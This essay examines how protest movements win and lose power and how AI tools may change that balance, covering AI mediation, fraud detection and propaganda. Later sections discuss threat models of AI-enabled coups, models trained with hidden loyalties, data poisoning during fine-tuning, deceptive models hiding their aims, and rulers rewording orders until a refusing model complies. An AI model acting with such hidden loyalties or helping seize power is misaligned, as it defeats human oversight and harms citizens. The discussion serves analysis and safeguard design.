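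Pinckney's data cover roughly 1,600 protests, strikes and other events during these transitions. The total number of events had no clear relationship with later democracy, but the type of event did. Transitions that ended without democracy averaged 8.4 events that were violent or aimed to secure power for one faction, compared with 4.7 in transitions that ended with democracy. Countries also ended up more democratic where workers and unions organised a larger share of the events, as they did in Tunisia's crisis of 2013. Pinckney stresses that these are correlations. Strong unions may be more common in countries that already had better prospects for democracy.

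Speed can create problems. Beissinger, who has compiled data on 345 revolutionary episodes, told RevDem about what he calls urban civic revolutions, which try to overthrow a government by filling central squares with as many people as possible. These revolutions win power more often than other kinds and can do so quickly. The Philippine uprising lasted four days, and Ukraine's Orange Revolution in 2004 about 17.

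In surveys from Ukraine, Egypt and Tunisia, most participants in the uprisings were only weakly committed to democratic values and cared more about corruption and the economy. The hastily formed coalitions behind such uprisings tend to produce quarrelsome, short-lived governments, which take over the old state with its corrupt networks intact. People gain political freedom, though it tends to decline again over time, and corruption, one of the main reasons they protested, barely changes.

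Chenoweth and Cebul found a similar gap between winning and getting results in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*. Of the 100 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 in which young people were more than half of the frontline participants, 56 succeeded, compared with 20 of the 63 in which young people had only a moderate presence. But youth participation was not associated with lower youth unemployment in later years, so young people may well protest against the new government too.

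The old rulers may also return. Clarke (2023), in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, counted 98 attempts to restore the old regime after 123 revolutions between 1900 and 2015. Only 22 succeeded, and the great majority of those overthrew governments that had come to power through largely nonviolent resistance. An attempt had about a 50% chance of success after a nonviolent revolution but about 10% after a very violent one, where the new rulers usually had their own army.

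About 30% of democratic revolutions have been reversed, compared with less than 10% of leftist and ethnonationalist ones, Clarke told Democracy Paradox. The difference is a poor argument for taking up arms, since most of the more durable revolutions established autocracies. Dahl and colleagues found no sign that violent campaigns make democracy more likely.

Clarke's count includes only attempts to bring back a version of the old regime by irregular means, so it would leave out a takeover by a new strongman and probably Kais Saied's self-coup in Tunisia. The share of democratic revolutions that end in renewed autocracy is therefore higher than 30%. Stanford CDDRL's *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*, a summary of a talk by Clarke, describes a long decline in successful counterrevolutions in the late twentieth century and a possible increase in the 2010s. Dahl and colleagues found roughly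 the same pattern with different data.

Clarke thinks new democratic leaders can protect themselves by keeping their coalition together and staying able to call people back onto the streets. According to Stanford CDDRL, Venezuela's new leaders did this in 1958. When officers attempted a coup after a largely unarmed revolution, hundreds of thousands of people came out and the generals retreated. Morsi's coalition was too divided to do the same, and in Sudan in 2021 even very large crowds failed. A crowd can stop a coup only if enough soldiers are still unwilling to fire on it.

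## What AI tools can and cannot add to citizens' power

AI tools can do some of the planning, mediating and negotiating that movements organised online often struggle with. Researchers have tested only some of the proposed uses, and the tests measured outcomes such as agreement within a small group, not effects on who governs a country.

### The case for using AI

Chenoweth starts from the falling success rate of mass movements. Governments already use AI against these movements, so those that avoid AI will fall further behind. In a 2025 lecture, Chenoweth lists jobs AI could do for organisers: work out who supports the ruler and where the money goes, write and translate messages, spot security threats, draft petitions and legal briefs, and test a plan against a simulated opponent before anyone risks arrest. Organisers would then have more time for strategy and for the slow arguments a democratic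 group needs to have.

Activists, social scientists and technologists added to the list at a workshop that Chenoweth convened at Harvard in December 2024. They suggested using AI to plan escape routes, mediate disputes within a movement, and keep working during an internet shutdown with small models that run offline. Some also hoped AI could identify infiltrators, which looks unwise because infiltrators, like dissidents, are rare. In a movement of 10,000 people with ten infiltrators, a system that was right 99% of the time would falsely accuse about 100 loyal members.

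*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a second workshop, held a year later. Most participants thought rejecting AI outright would put movements at a serious strategic disadvantage. They also agreed that people should remain responsible for strategy and give AI the well-defined, laborious tasks.

People often fail to act together because coordinating takes so much effort. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) argues that AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision, could take over part of that work. It describes three roles for them. A "cognitive prosthetic" would help people find reliable information and act on their considered aims. A "shield" would protect its user from surveillance, manipulation and cyberattacks. An "advocate" would assert the user's rights, for instance against a lawsuit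 meant to silence them. Lazar and Cuéllar expect capable agents to become cheap and widely available, though perhaps not the very best ones.

Citizens could also gain more than governments from identical AI tools. A government already has lawyers, analysts, translators and speechwriters, while most protest groups have few or none. A first competent legal adviser is probably worth more to such a group than a thousandth adviser is to a ministry. The argument is weaker where the ruler owns something that makes AI more useful, such as a police database.

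### Exposing abuses

The best example of citizens using AI to expose wrongdoing comes from Russia. After protests over alleged fraud in the 2011 parliamentary election, the authorities began to broadcast video from polling stations. Volunteers counted voters by hand in footage of the 2018 presidential election and compared their totals with the official turnout. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Vote of no confidence* (2024) describes how a group of programmers then automated the count. They trained their software, Revisor, to find ballot boxes of all shapes and to recognise the shoulder and arm movements of someone putting a paper into one, but chose not to train it to identify voters.

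In 2020 the group ran Revisor on the 2018 footage from 1,925 polling stations. It gave usable counts for 1,238 and failed at the other 687, often because of poor light or an oddly placed ballot box. In 11 of the 29 regions covered, the counts differed so much from the official turnout that the reported results could not have been accurate. Volunteers rechecked 198 stations and concluded that the software had, if anything, understated the violations.

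The authorities cut off public access to the video days before the parliamentary election of September 2021, citing a lack of money. The news outlet Meduza later obtained a leaked archive. Safonova (2022) reports in *The ruling Russian Party of Dead Souls* that 3,505 stations had good enough footage to analyse. Officially, 3.2 million people had voted there, but Revisor counted little more than 2 million. Its overall error compared with hand counts was 1.8%, far too small to explain the gap. Meduza's national estimate of about 17 million fake votes is less certain because it assumes that the 12 regions analysed were typical of Russia. However, a separate statistical method had already suggested about 14 million.

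A small group with AI can evidently document fraud that officials deny. But the deputies elected in 2021 kept their seats. In October 2022 police searched the homes of election monitors, the day after one of them presented the findings at a conference abroad. Many of Revisor's developers have left Russia. The software also needed footage that the government controlled. The government had installed the cameras in response to protests, and it ended public access to the feed once the cameras became dangerous to it.

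AI has helped people report abuses at less personal risk. During Nicolás Maduro's 2024 crackdown in Venezuela, activists used AI newscasters to report on repression so that no human presenter had to appear on screen, according to Chenoweth and colleagues. Governments also benefit from this technology, since they can fabricate footage or dismiss real footage as fake. They can also train software like Revisor to recognise faces in a crowd.

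### Gathering people

A chatbot can write to each supporter individually, answer questions and later check whether the person did what they had planned. Organisers who had tried this told the second Harvard workshop that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine. The organisers suspected that people liked feeling heard. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because nobody compared these people with similar people who received an ordinary message, and the novelty may wear off. Chenoweth and colleagues planned a rigorous evaluation of promising tools for the autumn and winter of 2026. Kenya's chatbots explained a tax bill that most people already opposed, so they provide little evidence on whether chatbots affect turnout.

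AI can also make a campaign look larger or more spontaneous than it is. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a method it calls "cyborg propaganda". An organiser uses an app to tell volunteers to attack a tax bill, for example. AI then writes a different post for each volunteer, imitating that person's style, and the volunteer publishes it from a real account with a couple of taps. The software measures which posts do well and adjusts the next round. Filters that look for fake accounts or repeated text miss these posts because the accounts are real and the wording varies.

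Much of this already exists. Investigative reporting cited by Kunst and colleagues found that LogiVote, a platform that writes unique comments for users to post, had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content in large volumes. They also describe campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's election in 2024.

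Kunst and colleagues also give the case in favour. Activists who oppose a large company may go unheard individually, so they could pool their posts, much as workers join a union. AI can also help people who hold a considered opinion but struggle to write persuasively. Under a dictatorship, thousands of people could publish at the same moment, so that the police could not single out whoever spoke first. In Granovetter's model, a crowd needs someone with a threshold of 0, meaning a person willing to act before anyone else does. An app that held every post until 5,000 people had signed up would remove that need, although police who obtained the list of names could use it to arrest them.

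The case in favour depends on four conditions: poor groups have access to the tools on much the same terms as rich ones, participants can see who wrote and paid for the instruction, they can change the text substantially, and the organiser is identifiable and accountable. Kunst and colleagues conclude that the commercial tools systematically fail all four. A movement could build a tool that met the last three, since they depend on its own choices, but the first depends on what everyone else can afford.

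Kunst and colleagues accept that researchers still dispute how well online influence campaigns persuade people. But fake crowds could do harm without persuading anyone. In Little's model, people protest more readily when they have precise information about what others plan to do. If any group can produce 5,000 convincing promises to march, people learn less from such promises, and real protesters may stay at home because they cannot tell whether the others exist. A legislator who receives 5,000 emails likewise cannot tell whether the senders are real. Physical attendance is much harder to fake, so easily produced AI messages may make street protest more valuable as evidence of what people want.

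### Deciding together

Movements need ways to agree on a programme, tactics and who speaks for them. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an early randomised trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed. An assistant like this might help rival factions keep talking, but they would still have to settle the disagreement themselves.

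Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, went further and tested an AI mediator. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. It used two versions of a Google DeepMind language model that is much weaker than today's models. The procedure, for groups of about five, was as follows:

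1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. The other model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice election among these predicted votes selects the best ones.
4. The members rank the selected statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
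5. The machine produces revised statements, and the members vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups of six people each had a randomly chosen member act as the human mediator. These mediators were trained and promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional.

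Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. But views also seemed to converge in rounds where the human mediator had written the better statement, so the quality of mediation may matter more than whether an AI does it.

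A mediator designed to win approval might side with the majority. To check, the researchers estimated how much weight each statement gave to minority views. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those written after the machine received criticisms. In a later online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, opinion moved on several issues. For example, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

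These groups were far smaller than a protest movement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, then finding common ground at each table, within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage. With tables of ten, a group as large as the Discord server on which Nepalis chose a prime minister would need six levels. Small distortions could build up from level to level, and Tessler and colleagues warn that large groups may get statements that are bland or based on opinions nobody expressed. They call for testing the idea in real settings.

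Citizens' limited time also restricts what AI tools can add. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can summarise thousands of opinions quickly, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. Lazar and Cuéllar's argument about delegation suggests that people would then lose two benefits of deliberating themselves. People who face one another may come to take others' interests seriously, and those who lose a vote are more likely to accept the result if they can see how the group decided. A movement has another reason to keep its members talking, because they may later have to trust one another in front of armed police.

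Some people may refuse an AI mediator altogether. Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of how information about AI-assisted deliberation affects people's willingness to take part, and concludes that some groups may be much less willing to accept it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the scholar Volpe's objection to the goal of agreement. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise agreement may work against real deliberation, which Habermas did not think should aim at consensus. This objection matters less for a movement that must give the generals one name by Friday than for people writing a constitution, where a vague sentence that everyone endorses can hide a dispute that returns later.

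The participants in these experiments also had little to gain from disagreeing. Malagasy activists who fought over who was the real Gen Z were competing for influence, and even a fair statement could not have given it to all of them. AI mediation looks most useful before a ruler falls, when a coalition needs a common programme and has no government posts to divide. A government could also use AI mediation, choosing the questions and participants and then presenting the resulting agreement as public support for its existing plans.

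### Bargaining

Egypt's young organisers in 2011 could not promise the generals that the crowd would go home, partly because they had no way to ask it. AI could help. Lazar and Cuéllar imagine associations whose AI agents consult millions of members and build coalitions with other people's agents. A movement with such a system could put a draft agreement to its supporters overnight, learn which clauses they would reject, and bring the generals an offer most of the crowd would probably honour.

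AI could also help prepare the negotiators by playing the army in rehearsals, pointing out loopholes in a draft agreement, or describing how similar deals broke down in other countries. Chenoweth warns that such coaching would draw mostly on the past 125 years of protest, and that methods that worked 60 years ago may not work against governments that have studied them. Chenoweth and colleagues add that models may lack local knowledge and tend to agree with whoever is asking. An organiser who hopes the army will not shoot could be killed after a model wrongly agrees.

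Better preparation would not solve the commitment problem that defeated Sudan's civilians. AI could help a movement notice early that the generals were breaking their word and call people back onto the streets, which might deter some breaches. But the generals could use the same kind of system to estimate how many people would return and how long they would stay.

A movement that uses AI to help it bargain also risks exposing its plans. Chenoweth warns against putting sensitive strategy into commercial platforms that have no commitment to human rights. An opponent who learns the minimum that protesters would accept can offer them no more than that. Lazar and Cuéllar describe a subtler danger, in which someone buys the company behind an AI companion that people already trust and quietly uses the companion to steer them.

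Running its own model would give a movement more control but not make it safe. Kunst and colleagues cite experiments in which 25 to 100 corrupted examples among 5,000 (0.5% to 2%) were enough to introduce harmful behaviour into models during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. An infiltrator who helped assemble a movement's training documents could therefore do lasting damage, so the movement would have to vet those documents carefully.

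### Winning elections

Election campaigns consist largely of tasks that AI does well, such as drafting leaflets, sorting voters' concerns and answering questions at any hour. AI tools should therefore help new parties that cannot afford professional staff. But Lazar and Cuéllar point out that such advantages tend not to last, because a method that helps one side in this election will be available to every side in the next. A new party may have only one good chance, soon after an uprising, so even a temporary lead could matter a lot.

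Lazar and Cuéllar also note that changing how people vote is very hard, and that even carefully targeted political advertising has little effect. They think AI companions could be different, because people are more easily influenced by someone they trust than by a stranger, and a machine can maintain millions of such relationships cheaply. They say nobody yet knows how well this would work. If it does work, it will favour whoever already runs the companions people use, which is unlikely to be a newly founded party.

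Bangladesh's student party lacked more than persuasion. AI could have written leaflets for all 300 constituencies, but it could not have supplied 300 candidates whom local people knew. It might even make such people scarcer. Chenoweth and colleagues worry that AI would take over the routine work through which organisers learn their trade, a concern close to Tufekci's point about digital organising. One remedy is for new members to canvass in person and let AI sort the notes afterwards.

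Campaign tools matter less where the ruler controls the ballot. Chenoweth and colleagues mention that activists in Belarus put forward a fake chatbot candidate to protest against limits on opposition. The candidate drew attention to those limits but had no chance of taking office.

### Watching the new rulers

Supporters go back to work after a victory, and many stop paying attention. Software could continue to compare each new decree with what a party promised, or search public contracts for companies that belong to ministers' relatives. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest monitoring officials for favouritism and self-dealing. This is one of the more promising uses of AI for citizens because it takes years of steady, dull work, which movements find hardest after the excitement has passed.

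But somebody still has to act on what the software finds. Nepal's newspapers counted Balendra Shah's ordinances without AI, and the detained journalists went free after politicians objected. An AI monitor would be most useful to people who already have some power over the government, such as opposition parties, courts and unions.

It would also need access to records. The best time to demand open contracts, published accounts and public video of vote counts is just after a ruler falls, while the movement is still strong. If these rights were put into law or the constitution, a later government could still repeal them, but it would have to do so openly.

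The new rulers can also watch citizens, and they may inherit the old government's cameras and files. Lazar and Cuéllar warn that AI agents could become "the perfect software Stasi", a reference to East Germany's secret police. Such agents could search many streams of surveillance data at once and act against the people they identified. Movements usually want to abolish the secret police, but they should probably want the databases deleted too, because even a government they support could misuse them.

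### When both sides have the tools

For most of these tasks, the benefit to citizens depends on what rulers gain at the same time. A deliberately simple model shows how. Suppose that influence is a side's share of all the effort that both sides put in. If citizens contribute $c$ and rulers $r$, and AI multiplies these by $a$ and $b$, the citizens' share is

$$s = \frac{ac}{ac + br}.$$

Let citizens start with 1 unit and rulers with 3. The numbers are invented, but they show the pattern.

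| Citizens' effort multiplied by | Rulers' effort multiplied by | Citizens' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 40% |
| 5 | 10 | 14% |

If AI made everyone ten times as capable, citizens' share of influence would stay the same, because only the ratio between the two multipliers matters. Citizens would reach a half share only if AI helped them three times as much as it helped their rulers. In the last row, citizens have become five times as capable but have lost almost half of their influence. Someone who looked only at what activists could now do would miss that loss.

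The ratio could rise or fall. Small groups may gain more because they start with so little, as argued above, but Kunst and colleagues expect elites in places with loose campaign finance rules to scale up further than any grassroots group could. Once content costs almost nothing to produce, elites can spend their money on recruiting people to post it and gathering data about whom to target. Unequal wealth is also a problem among citizens, since the formula would count both a wealthy lobby and a tenants' group as citizens.

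The model best fits contests for attention, because people have limited time to read. Participants in the first Harvard workshop spoke of a "volume war", in which audiences are overwhelmed by the quantity of content. The model fits other tasks badly. Once Revisor had counted the voters at a polling station, the government could not undo the count by acquiring ten times as much software, although it could and did hide the next video. Understanding a law or agreeing on a programme also depends mainly on what citizens themselves can do. Movements may therefore gain more from AI that finds things out or helps members agree than from AI that produces more messages.

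The calculation also leaves out timing. Until the other side catches up, the citizens' share is 77% if they get the tenfold gain first and 3% if the rulers do. Egypt's uprising took eighteen days, so a lead of a few months could be enough for citizens to remove a ruler, though not to govern afterwards. If the rulers have the lead, the movement may not survive long enough to catch up.

The model also treats all effort as interchangeable, although online posts cannot physically protect anyone from gunfire, and it assumes that people stay on one side. If a third of the rulers' effort comes from soldiers who decide to stand aside, the citizens' share rises from 25% to 33%, even if AI changes nothing. If those soldiers join the citizens, it reaches 50%, which is more than citizens gained in the table from having twice their rulers' multiplier. Tools that help a movement win over soldiers and officials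 could therefore matter more than tools that help it do everything else faster.

People can also go over to the rulers. When Egypt's revolutionary coalition split in 2013, about half of it backed the army. If half of the citizens' single unit joins the rulers, the citizens' share drops to 12.5%, and giving both sides better tools afterwards doesn't change that share.

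## Whether protest still works when rulers need fewer people

Winning over soldiers helps a movement only while the ruler depends on them. In all six countries where a government fell, armed people had turned on it or declined to fight for it. If AI took over those people's work, crowds as large as the ones in those countries might achieve nothing, and past uprisings would be a poor guide to future ones. Automation would also end the danger that soldiers keep power for themselves, as they did in Sudan and Madagascar, but whoever commands the machines could do the same.

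Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human security forces restrain a government even when they obey orders. A government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. AI could weaken this restraint too, and a state that could predict and stop unrest early might never face a large crowd. Whether a state could predict unrest is less certain, because it is hard to tell who will protest.

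### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group could exploit this. They give three reasons to think coups would become easier, even in long-established democracies, if AI surpassed the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could run robots capable of replacing soldiers.

Most directly, a leader could have a workforce loyal to nobody else. They don't expect this to happen by default, because lawmakers and the public would press for machines that obey the law. But a head of state often formally commands the army, and so has a respectable reason to want the army's machines to obey the head of state. They imagine a country that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles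 which comes first when the two conflict.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might replace engineers with AI that follows orders, then tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would help build its successors, including systems that an army later buys. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, but in April 2025 Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover. Such deception might become much harder to find if the company's AI were far better than the auditors'.

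The remaining reason is exclusive access. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the most dangerous capabilities. If AI also replaces most of a company's researchers, a few executives or officials could have capabilities that nobody else has or even knows about.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out. The table lists the routes to a coup that Forethought describes, with the checks that might stop each one.

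| Route to a coup | What could stop it beforehand | What could still stop it once it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one leader | Lawmakers, courts and journalists who contest the rules of command | Human units, if enough remain |
| Military AI secretly obeys someone else | Independent audits, whistleblowers at the company | Very little, since nobody expects the order |
| Someone hacks the military's AI | Better security, systems from several suppliers | Forces that the attacker could not reach |
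| Someone secretly builds a robot army | Inspections, and whistleblowers while people still staff the factories | The regular army, if it acts quickly |
| Officers or a ruler use AI to help with an ordinary coup | Elections, courts, a watchful press | Strikes, mass protest and defection |

Citizens' AI tools could help with much of the middle column, such as by searching procurement records for contracts that give one office control of too many weapons. The last row is the only one where mass protest matters much after the coup begins, and AI could weaken it even there. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable. Forethought imagines plotters hacking an AI adviser that most of the armed forces use, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has wide support and is already over. The Serbian police in 2000 could see one another ignoring the order to fire, but officers who all received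 the same false advice might each think that nobody else was hesitating.

### The arithmetic of refusal

A simple calculation shows how automation could make refusal less likely to stop an order. Suppose that an order to crush a protest works only if all 20 units that receive it obey, and that each obeys with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If machines that always obey replace $m$ of the units, the chance becomes

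$$0.9^{20-m}.$$

| Units automated | Chance that the order works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 15 | 59% |
| 20 | 100% |

Automating the first five units raises the ruler's chances by about 8 percentage points, but automating the last five raises them by 41. A government that is three-quarters automated could therefore still face a serious risk of refusal.

Few orders need every unit, though. If any 15 of the 20 were enough, the order would work about 99% of the time even without automation, because stopping it would take six separate refusals. Scattered disobedience is therefore a weak check. Rulers have more to fear from refusals that spread, as when the rest of Madagascar's forces followed CAPSAT within days.

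Automation could stop that spread early. Suppose the 20 units have refusal thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on, like the people in Granovetter's square, so that all of them end up refusing. If a machine replaces the unit with a threshold of 1, only the first unit refuses. Real mutinies are probably less fragile than this, but a ruler might become much safer by automating a few well-chosen units.

Partial automation can also be useless to a ruler if the human units all refuse together. Suppose they always make the same decision and refuse one order in ten. Then an order that needs them works 90% of the time, whether it needs twenty units or one. The ruler gains nothing until machines can do the whole job alone, and then human refusal stops mattering.

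### When a government can do without its people's work

Citizens could gradually lose their leverage, without a coup or anyone planning it, as AI takes over work in the economy, culture and government. Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment". Workers' pay has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. If companies could hire AI instead, unions would have less power over them, and governments would get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. 80,000 Hours points out that governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and content, because such people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Elections might continue even after governments lost that reason.

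In 2024, President Ruto's government in Kenya needed to raise hundreds of billions of shillings through a new tax bill. Its dependence on taxpayers gave Kenyans a grievance and something to withhold. A government funded by AI revenue would not have needed the bill, and would have had less need to listen to the people who opposed it.

History offers some support for the worry. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites gave up power and concludes that they did so because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers. Most European countries that introduced universal suffrage did so around major wars. Von Knebel thinks fear of armed citizens mattered much less, since countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. If people won the vote mainly because they were useful, protest alone may not protect it once they are no longer useful.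 But the review concentrates on transitions that rulers led or assisted and largely leaves out revolutions, so it probably understates the role of fear. It also reports that the British prime minister Earl Grey is believed to have described electoral reform as a way to prevent the need for revolution.

The closest existing parallel is a state funded by oil. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that AI could give governments and companies the same incentives as such a state, because their income would no longer depend on investing in people. Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway, whereas in the average rich country corporate taxes provided 11.5% in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for AI to reach a share of revenue similar to oil's in Saudi Arabia or Norway.

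But oil states vary a great deal. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute generous welfare in places like Oman to credible threats of revolt. On this account, rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still share wealth if they fear revolt.

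Drago and Laine doubt that fear will do the same job in an age of advanced AI. A ruler who shares wealth under threat can stop when the threat passes. Better surveillance could reveal nearly all plots, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed rising hopeless. Citizens of an AI-funded state might then lose the one form of leverage that citizens of oil states have kept. (Von Knebel mentions a prediction that autonomous weapons will also spread to groups outside government, which could restore some of the fear, but at the price of putting them in dangerous hands.)

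Norway escaped these problems, apparently because it was a stable democracy with competent officials before it found oil. A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* reasonably objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Drago and Laine also discuss, differ in too many other ways for a useful comparison. Drago and Laine have somewhat better evidence in a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

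### Two replies to gradual disempowerment

Davidson, who co-wrote work on AI-enabled coups, doubts that everyone would lose power gradually. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people would still own the companies and machines, could tax whatever AI earned, and would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. If AI does what its owners want, it is more likely that a few owners, executives and officials would end up with most of the power. This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but ordinary citizens can take little comfort from it, because most of them own little capital and would depend on the few who own a lot.

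Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it, such as people fighting back. A bank can fail simply because its customers believe it will, and people may likewise react to what they expect of AI long before it can do all their work. Jedlička calls the resulting break in social life a "social singularity", and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from it as well as from AI.

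This makes it less likely that citizens will lose their influence without resisting. It also suggests that the largest protests over AI could come while workers and soldiers still have leverage. But determined resistance often fails, as the protests described earlier show, and Jedlička's argument gives more reason to expect a conflict than to expect citizens to win it.

### How far automation has gone

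As of late 2026, governments still needed large numbers of people to use force. In Iran in January, police, militiamen and Revolutionary Guards did the shooting. In Sudan, commanders who change sides still matter because they bring hundreds of fighters with them. Neither government could have survived widespread refusal by its forces to follow orders.

Automation has gone further in watching people and choosing targets. Iran uses cameras to find women without the hijab, and Chinese police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers. Von Knebel notes that armies already use automated weaponry, including in the Gaza war, but thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel soon. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that military AI was still designed only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. Kenya's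 parliament uses AI to summarise bills and sort the public's comments, which is far from replacing the officials who carry out the laws.

Even partial automation could be dangerous, because seizing power takes far fewer people than governing. A government could automate enough force to hold a capital long before it could police every province. There might then be a period when someone could carry out a coup with machines but would still need millions of people to keep the country running. Strikes and refusals to cooperate could defeat such a coup afterwards, much as crowds reversed one in Burkina Faso within a week in 2015. No one knows how long that period would last.

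### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Designers could also build AI agents that refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should obey human laws. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates and assesses the idea, an agent would have to refuse an illegal action even when it served the person the agent worked for. Similarly, an employee who breaks the law on an employer's orders is still responsible. An article in Lawfare applies the proposal to government, where such agents would refuse to violate constitutional or criminal law, unlike what it calls "AI henchmen".

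At least one AI company, Anthropic, has adopted a similar aim. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. A passage from it, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The passage states Anthropic's intent but does not prove that a model would keep refusing under pressure from a determined government.

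Refusal also requires judging which orders are unlawful, and *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people sometimes disagree about where such limits should lie. When Kais Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament in 2021, the court that should have ruled on his emergency powers did not exist, so a machine that followed the law would have had no authoritative answer to rely on. A year later Saied introduced a new constitution, and the same machine might then have had to obey him. Forethought therefore wants rules against helping with coups as well as a general duty to obey the law.

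Machines would also refuse orders differently from soldiers. Twenty units that ran the same model would probably all make the same decision. If the model refused an unlawful order nine times in ten, the ruler would have a 10% chance of success, slightly worse than the 12% with twenty human units. But the ruler could reword the order and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one of ten worked would be 65%. Soldiers who had already refused would remember the earlier orders and might warn others. Designers could build in a similar safeguard by making the machines report every refused order to a court or parliament, as long as the ruler could not switch off the reporting or retrain the model.

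### Suppliers, unreliable machines and nervous allies

Even a fully automated force would need electricity, chips and spare parts, and people would have to provide these until robots could. Suppose AI did 90% of the work in an economy. A general strike could still stop nearly everything if the people doing the other 10% included those who kept the power stations running. But a much smaller group of workers would then have the leverage. A ruler could more easily watch them or buy their loyalty, and they might care little about everyone else's demands.

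Rulers may also find that their AI systems are not loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because they cannot imprison or frighten an AI agent that turns against them, and because automation will leave them with many redundant and angry citizens. 80,000 Hours suggests that people seeking power might hesitate to use AI they did not trust. This distrust could deter some coups, but if a ruler did lose control of the AI, citizens would not necessarily gain it.

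The ruler's allies are a more promising check. Dahl and colleagues suspect that protest worked well in the 1980s and 1990s partly because officials could expect a good life after the dictatorship. Officials couldn't count on that after an AI-enabled coup, since the new ruler could later replace even his closest supporters with machines. Generals, ministers and executives therefore have a selfish reason to stop one another from gaining sole control of powerful AI. This check works only if they recognise the danger before they help someone take power, because afterwards he may not need them.

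### Acting while rulers still need people

Nearly all these checks rely on people whose cooperation a ruler still needs, so citizens' AI tools would have to achieve their main results before that need ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that agreements to share power after highly capable AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Forethought likewise wants safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

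There could be little time to act. In *The Intelligence Curse*, an earlier version of the essay, Drago expected the outcome to become fixed between one and five years after AI that outperforms people at most economic activity becomes widely available. This is a guess, but Tunisians needed three years after their uprising just to agree on a constitution.

Davidson thinks people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears, because it would be slow enough to study and they would have powerful AI to help them. This is reasonable for problems that stay easy to reverse. But citizens' bargaining power would shrink as the evidence grew. By the time most government revenue came from AI, everyone could see the problem, but a tax revolt or general strike would put much less pressure on the government.

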